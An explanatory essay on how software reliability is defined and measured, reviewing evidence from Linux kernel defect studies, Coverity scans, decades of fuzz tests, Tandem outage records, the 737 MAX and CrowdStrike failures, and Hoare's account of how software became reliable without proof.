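# Has software become more reliable, and how far should critical software be written by AI?

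## What does it mean for software to be reliable, and how is it measured?

Software reliability is the probability that a program will work without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. The National Research Council's *Software Reliability Growth* (2015) applies this definition to both software and hardware. Engineers have worried about reliability for about as long as they have used the phrase "software engineering". In 1968, when Europe had about 10,000 working computers, some fifty specialists met at a NATO conference on software. *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (Cusick, 2019) reports that many described slipped schedules, lost effort and large numbers of bugs. Aircraft, car brakes and emergency telephone calls now depend on software.

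Societies have come to depend on software more each year since that conference, despite frequent predictions that it would become too unreliable for that. AI models now write a growing share of it. Judging whether that makes software better or worse requires a careful definition of "reliable", because the word covers several properties, and one can improve while another gets worse. For example, a program can have fewer mistakes per line than its predecessor and still crash more often.

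### Defects, failures and vulnerabilities

A defect, also called a fault or bug, is a mistake in the code that can make the program behave wrongly. A failure occurs when a running system does not do what it should. For example, a program that treats every fourth year as a leap year contains a defect, because 2100 will not be one. The defect will cause no failure until someone asks the program about a date after 28 February 2100. A defect in released code is called latent until somebody notices it.

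*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) adds the term "error" between defect and failure, defining it as a wrong state inside the running system. Many errors never reach the user, for instance because the program overwrites a wrong value before using it. A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do. The paper also counts it as a failure when a program does exactly what its specification requires but the specification is inadequate.

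A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can use to break a system's security. In ordinary use, the input that triggers a defect arrives by chance, which may take centuries. An attacker works out the input and sends it on purpose, so the input's rarity gives no protection. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) govern Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. The rules extend the term to insecure default settings, where every line of code may work as its programmer intended.

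Software does not wear out as a bearing does, because running a program does not change its instructions. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, describe software as pure design, meaning that its failures always result from design mistakes. A program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time until a programmer removes the defect.

Software failures are described with probabilities because nobody can be sure when an input that causes a failure will next occur, as Littlewood (2000) explains in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. Nobody can list all future inputs or knows which of the untried ones would cause a failure. The "input" may also include details such as what other programs on the same computer are doing at that moment, which is why some failures are so hard to reproduce. A program's reliability therefore depends on where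 and how it is used. Littlewood notes that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that a program unchanged for years can start failing when its users begin to do something new with it.

### How programmers find defects and keep them out

Testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. It can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. Cusick recounts that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra told the 1968 conference that testing was a very inefficient way to convince oneself that a program is correct. Fuzzing is a related, automated technique that takes little effort. A tool runs the program on very many generated inputs to see whether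 it crashes, so nobody has to work out the right answers beforehand. However, fuzzing usually misses errors that make a program return a wrong number without crashing.

In code review, another programmer reads a change before it goes into the product. A good reviewer can notice that the programmer who wrote the change misunderstood the task, which few tools can do, but reviewers get tired and miss things. Static analysis automatically checks code for suspicious patterns, such as a variable used before it is set, without running the code. It covers code that tests rarely run, but it also raises false alarms.

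Some methods rule out whole classes of defect. In C, a program can set aside room for 16 characters, accept 20, and write the last four over whatever comes next in memory. Attackers can use such overwrites to take control of a machine. Memory safety is a guarantee that a program never reads or writes memory it should not. Languages such as Java and Rust provide it for ordinary code by checking the program before or while it runs. Memory safety doesn't prevent faulty logic, so a memory-safe payroll program can still calculate the wrong salary.

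Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every input the specification allows. The proof still relies on a trusted base of things it does not prove: the specification, the model of the hardware and the software that checks the proof.

A coding agent is an AI model that writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little human input. It can introduce defects, as a human programmer does. It can also write tests, run a fuzzer, review changes and attempt proofs, so it could in principle make software more or less reliable overall.

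### Four measures and what they leave out

Arguments about whether software is improving mostly rely on four measures: defect density, failure rate, vulnerabilities disclosed per year, and the share of code that has been proved correct.

Defect density is the number of known defects divided by the size of the code, usually in thousands of lines (KLOC). A program of 50,000 lines with 100 known defects has a density of 2 per KLOC. The measure is easy to compute, which is probably why it has lasted, but both the defect count and the code size cause problems. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, point out that a line of assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions, is not comparable to a line in a higher-level language. A programmer who writes the same function in twice as many lines, with the same mistakes, halves the density without improving the software. Goruslu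 (2026), in *Learning from Past Mistakes*, adjusted for development effort instead when comparing defect density before and after a change of practice at a large software company.

Researchers also disagree about which defects to count and which lines of code to divide them by, so "defect density" can refer to different quantities. *A Longitudinal Study of Static Analysis Warning Evolution* (2019) divides the number of bug reports opened in a year by the average size of the code. *Quality of Open Source Systems from Product Metrics Perspective* (2015) describes one study that divided the total defects in all releases by the size of the last release, and another that divided by the number of lines programmers had changed.

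When defects are counted matters even more. Density rises while programmers are making mistakes and falls as they find and remove them. For one project of 22,444 lines, *Algorithm-driven Development* (2026) reports 4.90 defects per KLOC in testing and 0.089 after release, or about 110 defects against two, a 55-fold difference. One team's testing figure therefore can't be usefully compared with another team's figure after release.

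Failure rate is the number of failures per hour for a system that runs continuously, such as flight control, or per demand for one that mostly waits, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. It is much closer than defect density to what users care about. But a frozen screen and a fatal overdose each count as one failure unless somebody records severity separately. Chillarege (2024), in *Software Reliability*, gives the example of a financial application that works for thousands of customers while a currency feed running five minutes late causes upheaval among a few brokers. A single rate is a poor way to express whether that software has failed. Chillarege also estimates that over 90 percent of the problem reports an organisation receives may stem from data, settings or documentation, which means they need no change to the code and do not count towards defect density.

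The number of vulnerabilities disclosed per year is usually a count of entries in the CVE catalogue. The organisations that assign entries are often the makers of the affected products, and the CVE Program expects them to use judgement about what counts as a separate vulnerability. For example, two overflows should count as one vulnerability if one can happen only when the other does. People apply such rules differently. jericho.blog's *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean* (2026) adds that the 48,175 entries published in 2025 are not the same as the vulnerabilities disclosed that year, because the catalogue does not track disclosure dates.

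Yearly totals also keep changing long after the year ends. *Vulnerability Counts Are a Moving Target* (jericho.blog, 2020) reports that the staff of another database, VulnDB, spent eight years finding more vulnerabilities from 2012, which raised that year's total by 2,034, to 10,856. Comparing a new total with one that has had years to grow makes recent growth look too small. No yearly total includes the vulnerabilities that attackers have found and kept secret.

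The share of code proved is the fraction of a program, or of all software in use, that is covered by a formal proof. It does not measure what the proof establishes. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a proof checker will correctly accept the proof. The share also counts all lines equally, although a proof of ten thousand lines at the core of an operating system may protect more people than a proof of a million lines in a game.

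### How defects add up to failures

Defect density and failure rate are connected by a simple sum. Write λ₁ for how often ordinary use triggers the first defect, λ₂ for the second, and so on up to the last of N defects. The failure rate of the whole program is then

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N

*Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) assumes that no input triggers two defects at once and that the mix of inputs stays the same over time. Real programs break both assumptions now and then, but its prediction is a good guide to what matters.

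Take two invented programs of 10,000 lines each.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | 100 | 1 |
| How often use triggers each defect | once in 5,000 years | once a week |
| Defects per KLOC | 10 | 0.1 |
| Failures per year | 0.02 | 52 |

Program A has a hundred times the defect density of Program B but fails 2,600 times less often. Halving the number of defects in A would prevent one failure a century, while removing the single defect in B would prevent one a week. Defects like those in A, which each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years, do occur in real software. About a third of the defects in some large IBM systems were roughly that rare, according to data that Littlewood reproduces.

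These rates are for one copy in continuous use. If a million copies of Program A were running continuously, users would see about 20,000 failures a year, and each defect would cause about 200 of them. Wide use therefore exposes defects that a single user would be unlikely to encounter in a lifetime.

Use also tends to expose the defects that cause failures most often first. If programmers remove each defect after it causes a failure, the failure rate falls, which engineers call reliability growth. Bishop and Bloomfield use this to derive an upper bound on the rate. A defect with failure rate λ remains undetected after a period of use T with probability e^(−λT), so its expected contribution to the later failure rate is λe^(−λT). This is small when λ is large, because the defect has almost certainly been removed, and also when λ is small, because the defect rarely causes a failure. Its maximum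 is 1/(eT), at λ = 1/T, so the expected failure rate from N defects is at most N/(eT).

With 100 defects at the start and ten years of use, the ceiling is about 3.7 failures a year. Program A's rate of 0.02 is far below it, so the number of defects alone is a rather poor guide to the actual rate. Program B is far above its own ceiling of 0.04, so it must be new, or nobody is fixing it. The calculation optimistically assumes that programmers repair every defect at its first failure and never introduce a new one in doing so.

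### Defects present and defects found

*Facing the Facts* (2008) stresses that the number of defects people put into a product can only be estimated, although the discussion so far has treated it as known. People can count only the defects they have found and reported, and that number depends on how hard they looked.

A rise in reported defects can mean that the code is worse, that people searched more, or that they were more willing to report what they found. The count alone is not enough to tell which. Suppose one version of a product contains 1,000 defects and its makers find 10 percent of them. If the next version contains 500 and a better tool finds 40 percent, reported defects rise from 100 to 200 even though the actual number has halved.

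Fenton and Neil describe a case where this seems to have happened. In two releases of a large commercial system with many hundreds of modules, almost all the defects that testers found before release were in modules that later showed almost no defects in operation. Ranking the modules by defect density before release would have put them in roughly the wrong order, with the most reliable ones last. Fenton and Neil suggest that testers had examined the modules with high counts thoroughly. They had no data on testing effort, so this is a plausible conjecture.

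Security counts have the same weakness, perhaps in a worse form, because so few people do the searching. *Buying Into the Bias* (jericho.blog, 2013) describes a talk at that year's Black Hat security conference in which the editor of the CVE catalogue and a co-presenter showed how a single researcher can shift the statistics. *Stop Using Vulnerability Counts to Measure Software Security*, in Communications of the ACM, compares two aircraft mechanics, one who describes a thousand-point checklist and has found no problems, and another who has ten years of notes on everything she has found and fixed. A count of known faults favours the first mechanic's plane, but most people would rather fly on the second's. Using the count to judge engineers makes matters worse, because the easiest way to lower it is to stop admitting mistakes.

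Failures in service are less subject to this distortion because users run into them without looking, though someone still has to report them. One way to estimate how many latent defects remain is seeding, in which engineers deliberately plant defects and count how many the testers find. If testers find 40 of 50 planted defects and 120 natural ones, the natural total should be about 150, with 30 left. The National Research Council warns that the choice of planted defects can bias the result. If the planted defects were easier to spot, and testers had found only 30 percent of the natural ones, 280 natural defects would remain.

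## Are there fewer defects per line of code than there used to be?

Some code has fewer defects per line than it used to. Between 2003 and 2011, the density of about a dozen kinds of defect fell by more than half in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on servers and Android phones. The evidence for business software is much weaker. When researchers repeated an old test on small Unix programs in 2020, they found no improvement since the 1990s. None of this evidence covers the code in aircraft or medical devices.

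Defect counts depend heavily on how people search for defects, so the best evidence comes from running the same search on old and new versions of the same software. Few researchers have done this over a long enough period to show a trend.

### One set of checks on many versions of Linux

*An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2001) applied 12 static checkers to 21 versions of the kernel from a seven-year period. Each checker searched for violations of one rule. One looked for code that requests memory and uses the address it gets back without checking it. If no memory is free, that address is a null pointer, which leads nowhere, and the code can crash. Other checkers looked for code that locked shared data and never unlocked it, or that used memory after giving it back. The checkers found 1,025 defects. For some kinds of defect, drivers (the code that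 operates particular devices) had up to seven times the error rate of the rest of the kernel.

The number of these defects per line of code in the Linux kernel roughly doubled between version 1.0 in 1994 and version 2.4.1 in 2001. The code grew more than 17-fold, while the number of these defects grew more than 33-fold.

A decade later, *Faults in Linux* (Palix, Thomas and colleagues, 2011) repeated the exercise on newer versions, and *Faults in Linux 2.6* (Palix, Thomas and colleagues, 2014) extended it to version 3.0. Chou's group had never released its checkers, so Palix and colleagues rewrote ten of the twelve from the published descriptions and tried them first on version 2.4.1. They found 569 defects there, far fewer than Chou's 1,025. The two totals are not comparable, because Chou's group had inspected only 602 of its reports by hand and had skipped code for processors other than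 the usual PC type, and the rules probably differed in detail. But Palix and colleagues' own figures can be compared with each other, because they used the same rules on every version and sorted real defects from false alarms by hand. The table shows these figures, some calculated from the percentages they report.

| Version | Released | Lines of code | Defects found | Defects per KLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
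| 2.4.1 | 2001 | 2.1 million | 569 | 0.27 |
| 2.6.0 | 2003 | about 3.6 million | 751 | about 0.21 |
| 3.0 | 2011 | over 9 million | about 845 | under 0.09 |

From 2.6.0 to 3.0 the code grew by 160 percent but the number of defects by only 12.5 percent, so defects per line fell by 57 percent. Programmers introduced these defects in growing numbers, but in many versions they removed more than they added. They introduced 5.7 defects per thousand file changes in the first ten versions and 3.4 in the next ten, after which the rate rose slowly to 4.1. The later part of the improvement probably came more from repairs than from more careful writing.

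A kernel's defect density could also fall because it gained code in which these mistakes cannot occur. Palix and colleagues ruled this out by counting the places where each mistake was possible, such as every call that might return a null pointer. The kernel had 27 to 30 such places per thousand lines throughout the period, so programmers were leaving mistakes in a smaller share of them.

Programmers may have cleaned up only the kinds of mistake they had been told about, and this is harder to rule out. Chou's list had been public since 2001, and kernel developers were using several tools that searched for items on it. Palix and colleagues think the tools had only a small effect on these defects, although versions with more tool-based repairs did tend to lose more of them (a correlation of 0.64). They also looked at a newer method of locking data, which entered the kernel about a year before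 version 2.6.0. They found at most 13 defects in its use in any version, a much lower rate than for the older methods, but the programmers who used it were unusually experienced. The checkers did not cover memory leaks, or most defects that depend on the timing of several processors. The evidence for a fall is strong for a dozen fairly simple kinds of mistake, but only suggestive for other kinds.

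Defect density fell most clearly in code that people paid attention to. Drivers, notorious for defects in 2001, had only an average defect rate from version 2.6.19 onwards. The new file system btrfs arrived with 36 of these defects and had six left in version 3.0, eleven versions later. Files in the youngest half of the kernel had about twice the defect rate of the next youngest quarter, and commonly compiled code mostly had a lower rate than rarely compiled code. These results fit the idea that code becomes more reliable as people use and repair it.

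The most recent series is harder to interpret. In Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025), Derek Jones, who studies data on software engineering, analyses 90,760 fixes to defects introduced in versions 3.12 to 6.13 (2013 to early 2025). After version 3.14, the rate of fixes rose sevenfold in the first 200 days after a release and threefold in the period after those 200 days. This could mean the code got worse, but Jones points out that more users and heavier fuzzing would have the same effect. Kernel developers also only began to log which change had introduced each defect in 2013, so the earliest versions may seem to have fewer defects because the practice had not yet spread. We can't tell from the data whether defect density has risen or fallen since 2011.

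### Yearly scans with a commercial tool

Chou's research led to Coverity, a commercial static analysis tool. Its makers have scanned open-source projects for free since 2006, at first with the US Department of Homeland Security, and publish a well-known series of reports on defect density. Linux Today's *Analyzing 450 Million Lines of Software Code* (2013) gives the averages from one report as 0.69 defects per thousand lines for open-source code and 0.68 for proprietary code. Synopsys' *Coverity Scan Report Finds Open Source Software Quality Outpaces Proprietary Code* (2014) reports 0.59 for open-source programs in C and C++. Synopsys' *Coverity Scan Open Source Report 2014* (2015), which also covers Java and C#, reports 0.61 for open-source code and 0.76 for commercial code, down from 0.66 and 0.77 a year earlier.

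The figures don't establish that both kinds of software were improving, although Synopsys, which had bought Coverity, concluded that they were. The company's own margin of error is 0.09 either way, which is larger than either change. The commercial sample also grew from 700 million lines to 9.1 billion within the year, so its two averages mostly describe different programs. The open-source sample had been growing for years too. Linux Pro Magazine's *Code Analysis* puts it at 55 million lines in 2008, about a ninth of its size in the 2014 report.

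Defect density also depends on how code and defects are counted. Coverity's *Scan Report on Open Source Software* (2008) leaves comments and blank lines out of the code size, whereas Chou and colleagues included them when they measured the kernel. If a quarter of a file is comments and blank lines, leaving them out raises its defect density by a third. Synopsys also adds new checkers to Coverity from time to time, which can raise a program's defect density even if its code hasn't changed.

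Repeated scans of a single project by one person give a cleaner comparison. Corbet (2014), in *One year of Coverity work*, reports that the kernel developer Dave Jones ran Coverity on successive Linux releases with almost every option switched on. Defect density fell from 0.68 in version 3.11 to 0.52 in version 3.17, about a year later. Jones had feared it would rise because so much new code was being added. But he thought only a small minority of the warnings pointed to serious defects. The most common warning was for dead code, which can never run, and some of that code was dead only because of the options he had chosen.

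Recent scans of Linux by other people show how much such choices matter. Coverity Scan's *My Linux Kernel Static Analysis* (2023) gives a defect density of 0.44 for June 2023. Coverity Scan's *xvim/linux-kernel* (2025) gives 1.03 for March 2025, and Coverity Scan's *ChelsyRatnawat/linux* (2025) gives 0.75 for August 2025. The kernel's quality can hardly have changed that much in so little time. The August scan covered 14 million lines and the other two more than 20 million. Between the March scan and the previous one, seven weeks earlier, 20,963 warnings disappeared, far more than programmers could plausibly have fixed in that time.

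These densities count only outstanding warnings. In the 2023 scan, 1,144 of the 10,239 warnings were neither outstanding nor fixed, presumably because somebody had dismissed them as false alarms. A project can therefore lower its density by dismissing warnings, without changing any code.

### Thirty years of random input

Barton Miller's group at the University of Wisconsin invented fuzzing, an idea that dates from 1988 (*Introduction to Fuzz Testing*, 2025). The group has since fed random characters to Unix utilities, which are small command-line programs for tasks such as searching text and compiling code. A utility fails if it crashes or hangs. This is the nearest thing to a single test of software repeated over thirty years. *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2020) reports the 2020 round and the main results of the earlier ones.

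| Year of study | System | Utilities that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Unix systems of the time | 25–33% |
| 1995 | Linux | 9% |
| 2006 | MacOS | 7% |
| 2020 | Linux | 12% |
| 2020 | MacOS | 16% |
| 2020 | FreeBSD | 19% |

Reliability improved at first. In *Fuzz Revisited*, Miller, Koski and colleagues found that every system tested in both 1990 and 1995 had become noticeably more reliable, and that the free Linux and GNU utilities did better than the commercial ones. The progress then seems to have stopped. In 2020, Miller and colleagues concluded that reliability had at least not improved.

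The apparent deterioration since 1995 is doubtful, because the 2020 test was harder. The largest input in the earlier rounds was 100 kilobytes, and nine of the utilities that failed in 2020 failed only on larger inputs. Without those failures, the failure rate for Linux would be 6 of 74 utilities, or 8 percent, about the same as in 1995. The rate for MacOS would be 8 of 76, or 11 percent, somewhat above the 7 percent of 2006. The set of utilities also changed, because people stopped using some programs and replaced others.

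The failure rate is measured per program rather than per line of code. If a utility doubles in size while its defect density halves, it contains as many defects as before and may well crash as often. So if the utilities grew, their defect density could have fallen while the failure rate stayed flat.

Even so, the details are not encouraging. Five of the utilities that had failed in earlier rounds failed again in 2020, each for a different reason than before, so programmers had fixed the old defects, but the tests found others that were either new or previously undetected. Several of the defects dated from 1994, and Miller and colleagues note that regular use of their simple method could have caught them much earlier. Others were only a year or two old. Many were elementary, such as a loop that copies text without checking whether there is room for it.

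The kernel and the utilities probably differ mainly in the attention they get. More than a thousand people contributed to some of the kernel versions that Palix and colleagues studied, and some of those people searched for defects with automatic tools. Few people have a reason to look for defects in a program that has indexed source code in the same way since the 1980s. This is a conjecture, but it fits what happened to the kernel's drivers.

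### What companies' records show

Most software belongs to companies, and outsiders cannot test old versions of it. The evidence on it comes from the companies' own records, which go back further but are much harder to compare.

Some of the best-known early figures come from a 1984 paper by Victor Basili and Barry Perricone on a Fortran program of about 90,000 lines. Shape of Code reproduces their table, in which modules of more than 200 lines had 6.4 errors per KLOC and modules of up to 50 lines had 16.0. The 0.61 in the 2014 Coverity report does not show a tenfold improvement on these numbers, because Basili and Perricone counted errors that people had recorded, while Coverity counts patterns that one tool can recognise. The tool would miss a wrong formula for a satellite's orbit, for instance, if the code were otherwise tidy.

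The same table also gives densities for only the modules with at least one error. For the smallest modules, the density rises from 16.0 to 65.0. A 50-line module with a single error has a density of 20 per KLOC, so leaving out the error-free modules makes short modules look much more error-prone than they are. Some later studies did leave them out, including a 1990 study of a military communications system, which dropped 62 percent of its modules because they had no errors and concluded that the best module size was about 225 lines.

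Derek Jones considers such claims about the ideal module size debunked. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Jones, 2020) extends this judgement to various claims based on defect-density data, which Jones says others have shown to be flawed. Jones adds that the hypotheses are therefore unproven, not refuted. Shape of Code's *1970s* goes further, saying that researchers are hardly closer to understanding what makes software reliable than they were at the end of that decade, although tools for finding mistakes have improved enormously. Jones also warns that low defect densities can be misleading. When two researchers found unusually few reported defects per line in three climate models and inferred high quality, Jones drew the opposite conclusion, because each model tends to run at one site and nobody knows exactly what the right output would be, so most defects would go unnoticed.

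The longest commercial series comes from QSM, a firm that sells software for estimating the cost and duration of projects. QSM's *Long Term Trends in Software Development* draws on more than 10,000 business projects, such as payroll and billing systems, completed since 1980. Defect density before release was higher after 2000 than in the 1980s and 1990s. But the typical time a new system ran before showing a defect in its first month of service rose from 3.5 days in the 1980s to 5.4 days in the last decade. QSM suggests that teams now find and fix more defects before release.

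That may be right, but the releases also got much smaller. The median amount of new and changed code per project fell by about 75 percent over the same period, while the increase from 3.5 to 5.4 days between defects means only about 35 percent fewer defects per day. Defects therefore appeared about 2.6 times as often per line of new or changed code as in the 1980s. This is a rough calculation from medians, and it leaves out old code in the same system and any growth in the number of users. Still, the QSM data give no good reason to think that released business software has fewer defects per line than it used to.

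QSM's projects are also not a random sample. They come from the firm's clients, QSM accepts about 40 percent of the projects submitted, and only 44 percent of those in its database include defect data. Companies that keep careful records and share them are probably better than average at other things too. Results also vary by type of software. *They Just Don't Make Software Like They Used to* (Putnam, 2013) compared QSM's data from 2010 and 2013 and found that engineering systems had improved while business systems had got worse.

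There is better evidence that a particular organisation can improve. In *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter studied 7,545 defects from twenty years of work on one inventory system of 7.7 million lines. Over that time the firm rose from the lowest to the highest of the five levels of the Capability Maturity Model, a standard for how systematically an organisation plans, reviews and tests its work. At higher levels, a defect was significantly less likely to be severe. The benefit was greater for large or complex projects and smaller where the requirements were unclear. Because the study covers one system in one firm, differences between firms or systems can't explain the result, but other improvements over those twenty years, such as better programming tools, might. The result concerns the severity of the defects found, not their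 number per line.

### Lower density in much larger programs

A fall in defect density reduces the number of defects only if the code grows by a smaller factor than density falls. A system of 1 million lines with 5 defects per thousand lines contains 5,000 defects, while a system of 50 million lines with 0.5 per thousand contains 25,000. Between 2003 and 2011, the Linux code grew to 2.6 times its size while its defect density fell to 43% of its earlier value, which left slightly more defects.

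The same arithmetic may explain a puzzling result from Hewlett-Packard, described by Harter and colleagues. The company set out to cut both its defect density after release and its number of serious defects tenfold in five years. After nine years, density had fallen sixfold but serious defects only 2.5-fold. The first figure is a density and the second appears to be a count, so growth in the code could account for the difference. If Hewlett-Packard's code had grown 2.4-fold in those nine years, serious defects per line would also have fallen sixfold. The programme may also have mostly removed trivial defects.

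The total number of defects in a large system also overstates how many can affect any one user, because nobody runs all of the code. When Palix and colleagues compiled Linux 2.4.1 with its default settings for an ordinary PC, the result used about 175,000 of the 2.1 million lines. Defects in the other 92 percent, much of it drivers for devices the PC did not have, could not crash that PC.

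## Do running systems fail less often, and how did they come to work without proof?

Some systems fail far less often than their defect counts would suggest. In 1985 the software on one maker's business computers contained perhaps 4,000 defects, yet it caused an outage only about once in every 50 years of running time. Later records are too patchy to show whether software in general has become more dependable. Defective programs can still work because most defects hardly ever cause a failure, and use soon exposes the few that often do.

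### Outages at Tandem

Tandem Computers sold fault-tolerant systems, which contain spare parts that take over when something breaks. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) analysed the failures that Tandem's customers reported over seven months, on more than 2,000 systems with over 1,300 years of combined running time. There were 166 failures, or one per 7.8 years of running time. Gray thought customers reported only about half of their failures, which would put the real interval nearer four years. Conventional systems of the time failed every week or two.

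About a third of the failures came from new products with a recurring problem. Gray excluded these and the failures of discs that had no duplicate, then sorted the remaining 107 by cause.

| Main cause | Share of failures | Average running time between such failures |
|---|---|---|
| Administration (operation, maintenance, configuration) | 42% | 31 years |
| Software | 25% | 50 years |
| Hardware | 18% | 73 years |
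| Environment, such as power cuts | 14% | 87 years |

Tandem supplied about 4 million lines of code, and Gray guessed that one defect per thousand lines survived review and testing, or about 4,000 defects in all. If together they caused one outage every 50 years, the average defect caused one every 200,000 years. Even if Gray's guess was several times too high, the average defect would have caused an outage only once in tens of thousands of years.

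The design kept many software failures from becoming outages. Each module checked its own data and stopped as soon as it detected an error, and a second copy then took over and retried the operation. Gray conjectured that this usually works because most defects left in mature software depend on temporary conditions, such as the exact timing of two events, which have changed by the second attempt. He called such defects Heisenbugs because they tend to vanish when a programmer looks for them.

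*A census of Tandem system availability between 1985 and 1990* (Gray, 1990) reports that software's share of reported outages had risen to 62 percent five years later. Hardware and maintenance had become much more reliable, which raises software's share even if software gets no worse. If software had still caused one outage every 50 years, the systems would have failed about once every 31 years, compared with once every 11 years in the 1985 analysis. If the overall failure rate had not changed, software outages would have become 2.5 times as frequent. But Tandem's code was growing by about 20 percent a year in 1985, and five years of such growth would also have multiplied it by 2.5. Even then, software outages per line of code would have stayed about the same.

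### Later records

Few people outside computer companies have had data as good as Gray's. According to All Things Distributed's *Back-to-Basics Weekend Reading* (2017), his 1985 report was for a very long time the only study of reliability in production computer systems. QSM's records of business projects suggest a modest improvement since the 1980s, but repeated fuzz tests of Unix utilities suggest no improvement since the 1990s.

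Counts of car and medical device recalls are hard to interpret. The number of software recalls was bound to rise as manufacturers put software into more products. If three times as many models contain software and software recalls double, recalls per model with software have fallen by a third. Someone also has to decide to issue a recall, and that decision depends on how strict regulators are and how cheap the remedy is. Counts of cloud outages are similarly hard to interpret, because far more businesses now rent computing from a few large providers.

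Many failures leave no record. In *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure*, Hatton (2001) points out that most PC crashes leave no trace after a restart. After a Chinook military helicopter crashed in Scotland in 1994, investigators found no evidence that its engine-control software had failed, and the official verdict blamed the pilots. Hatton objects that the lack of a diagnosis does not show that nothing failed. The British government withdrew the finding against the pilots in 2011.

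Deaths are harder to overlook. *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (Hoare, 1996) cites an analysis of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers. Software errors explained only ten or so of them, mostly through wrong doses of radiation in cancer treatment. Tony Hoare, a computer scientist who had pioneered the mathematical proof of programs, took this as a sign that software errors were a much less serious problem than he and others had predicted.

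### The 737 MAX and CrowdStrike

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people, more than thirty times the number of deaths in Hoare's count. A program called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

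The program met its specification. Tests against that specification would have found nothing wrong, and a proof would have succeeded. Avižienis and colleagues count an inadequate specification as a source of failure, so by their definition these were software failures. A count restricted to coding errors would probably exclude them. The low death toll of 1996 may therefore partly reflect how people defined a software failure.

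The crashes also show that people can die when defects are found through use. The first crash killed 189 people and exposed the danger. The second came more than four months later, while Boeing was still working on a change to the software.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The update made CrowdStrike's program try to read a twenty-first value when it had received only twenty. Because part of the program ran inside the core of the operating system, the whole machine crashed. Many machines crashed again at every restart, so staff had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

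For each machine this was a single crash, which hardly changes its failure rate over several years. If 8.5 million machines each crashed once a year at unrelated times, there would be about 23,000 crashes a day, and they would not make the news. The harm came from the machines crashing at the same time. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail at once from a shared cause.

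Spare equipment gives little protection against a faulty update. Gray calculated that the Tandem systems had about 50,000 hardware faults, and because spare parts took over, fewer than one in a thousand interrupted service. But a spare computer that has installed the same faulty update will crash too. As more organisations run the same program and update it on the same day, the worst single failures can grow even while average failure rates fall. One event can't establish a trend, but the conditions for a repeat are common.

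Installing updates and putting them off both carry risks. Gray found that changes to a system caused many outages, which is a reason to leave a working system alone. But a Tandem study had found that a high percentage of outages came from known defects whose fixes were available but the customer had not installed. Most of Tandem's customers chose to wait before installing fixes. Waiting is riskier with security software, which needs updates to counter new attacks.

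### Hoare's four causes

Hoare estimated that professionally written programs reached customers with 1 to 10 errors per thousand lines of code. At that rate, a telephone exchange with 10 million lines would contain 10,000 to 100,000 errors. Yet exchanges with even more code ran continuously, through thousands of updates a year, and almost nobody had proved any of that code correct. Hoare attributed this to four practices that software shares with the rest of engineering: management, testing, fixing errors in products already in use, and over-engineering.

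Good management reduces the number of defects programmers write. Hoare describes companies in which the most experienced designers review every part of a specification before anyone starts to code. Designers then have to defend their decisions to colleagues, and redo the work if they fail to convince them. These reviews can catch mistakes in the specification that later tests of the code would miss. Hoare thought that finding a single error at this stage could justify all the effort.

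The value of testing was harder to explain, because tests cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Hoare drew his answer from factories, where a good manager responds to a failed test by looking for the cause in the production line as well as mending the product. In software, the production line is the team and its methods. If a program passes severe tests at the first attempt, the team probably works carefully, so the untested parts are probably sound too.

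This inference does not hold if programmers adapt the program to the tests. Hoare therefore recommended writing many more tests than anyone would have time to run, and picking some at random at the last minute. Companies also kept the tests that had exposed earlier defects and ran them again after every change, often overnight. This stopped old mistakes from returning, although the tests reportedly ran less than 30 percent of the code.

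Removing errors as they turn up in use works better than one might expect. Hoare observed that correcting them one at a time makes a program noticeably more reliable. He suggested that some errors cause failures immediately, while a much larger number hardly ever do. People use even general-purpose programs in very repetitive ways, so errors in the operations they use most are soon found. Users also learn to avoid some of the other errors, often without reporting them.

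Over-engineering stops many defects from causing failures without removing them. Programmers add checks for conditions that should never arise, set time limits on every exchange with another program, and ignore messages that look implausible. Some systems run "audit" programs that search the main tables for suspicious entries and reset them to safe values. Hoare reports that such audits lengthened the time between crashes of one kind of system from hours to months. Resetting entries occasionally loses a call in a telephone exchange, but in air traffic control it might lose the record of an aircraft.

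Fast recovery helps in a similar way. In Gray's example of a conventional system, an operator noticed a fault within about three minutes, but users needed 90 minutes to get back to work, mainly because the network of terminals was slow to restart. With one such outage every two weeks, the system was available 99.6 percent of the time. If recovery took one minute, the same system with the same defects would be available 99.995 percent of the time.

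All this protection takes extra code, which can have its own defects. Hoare mentions that programmers often copied working code and altered the copy to avoid disturbing the original. Years later, somebody had to find and repair the same error separately in each copy.

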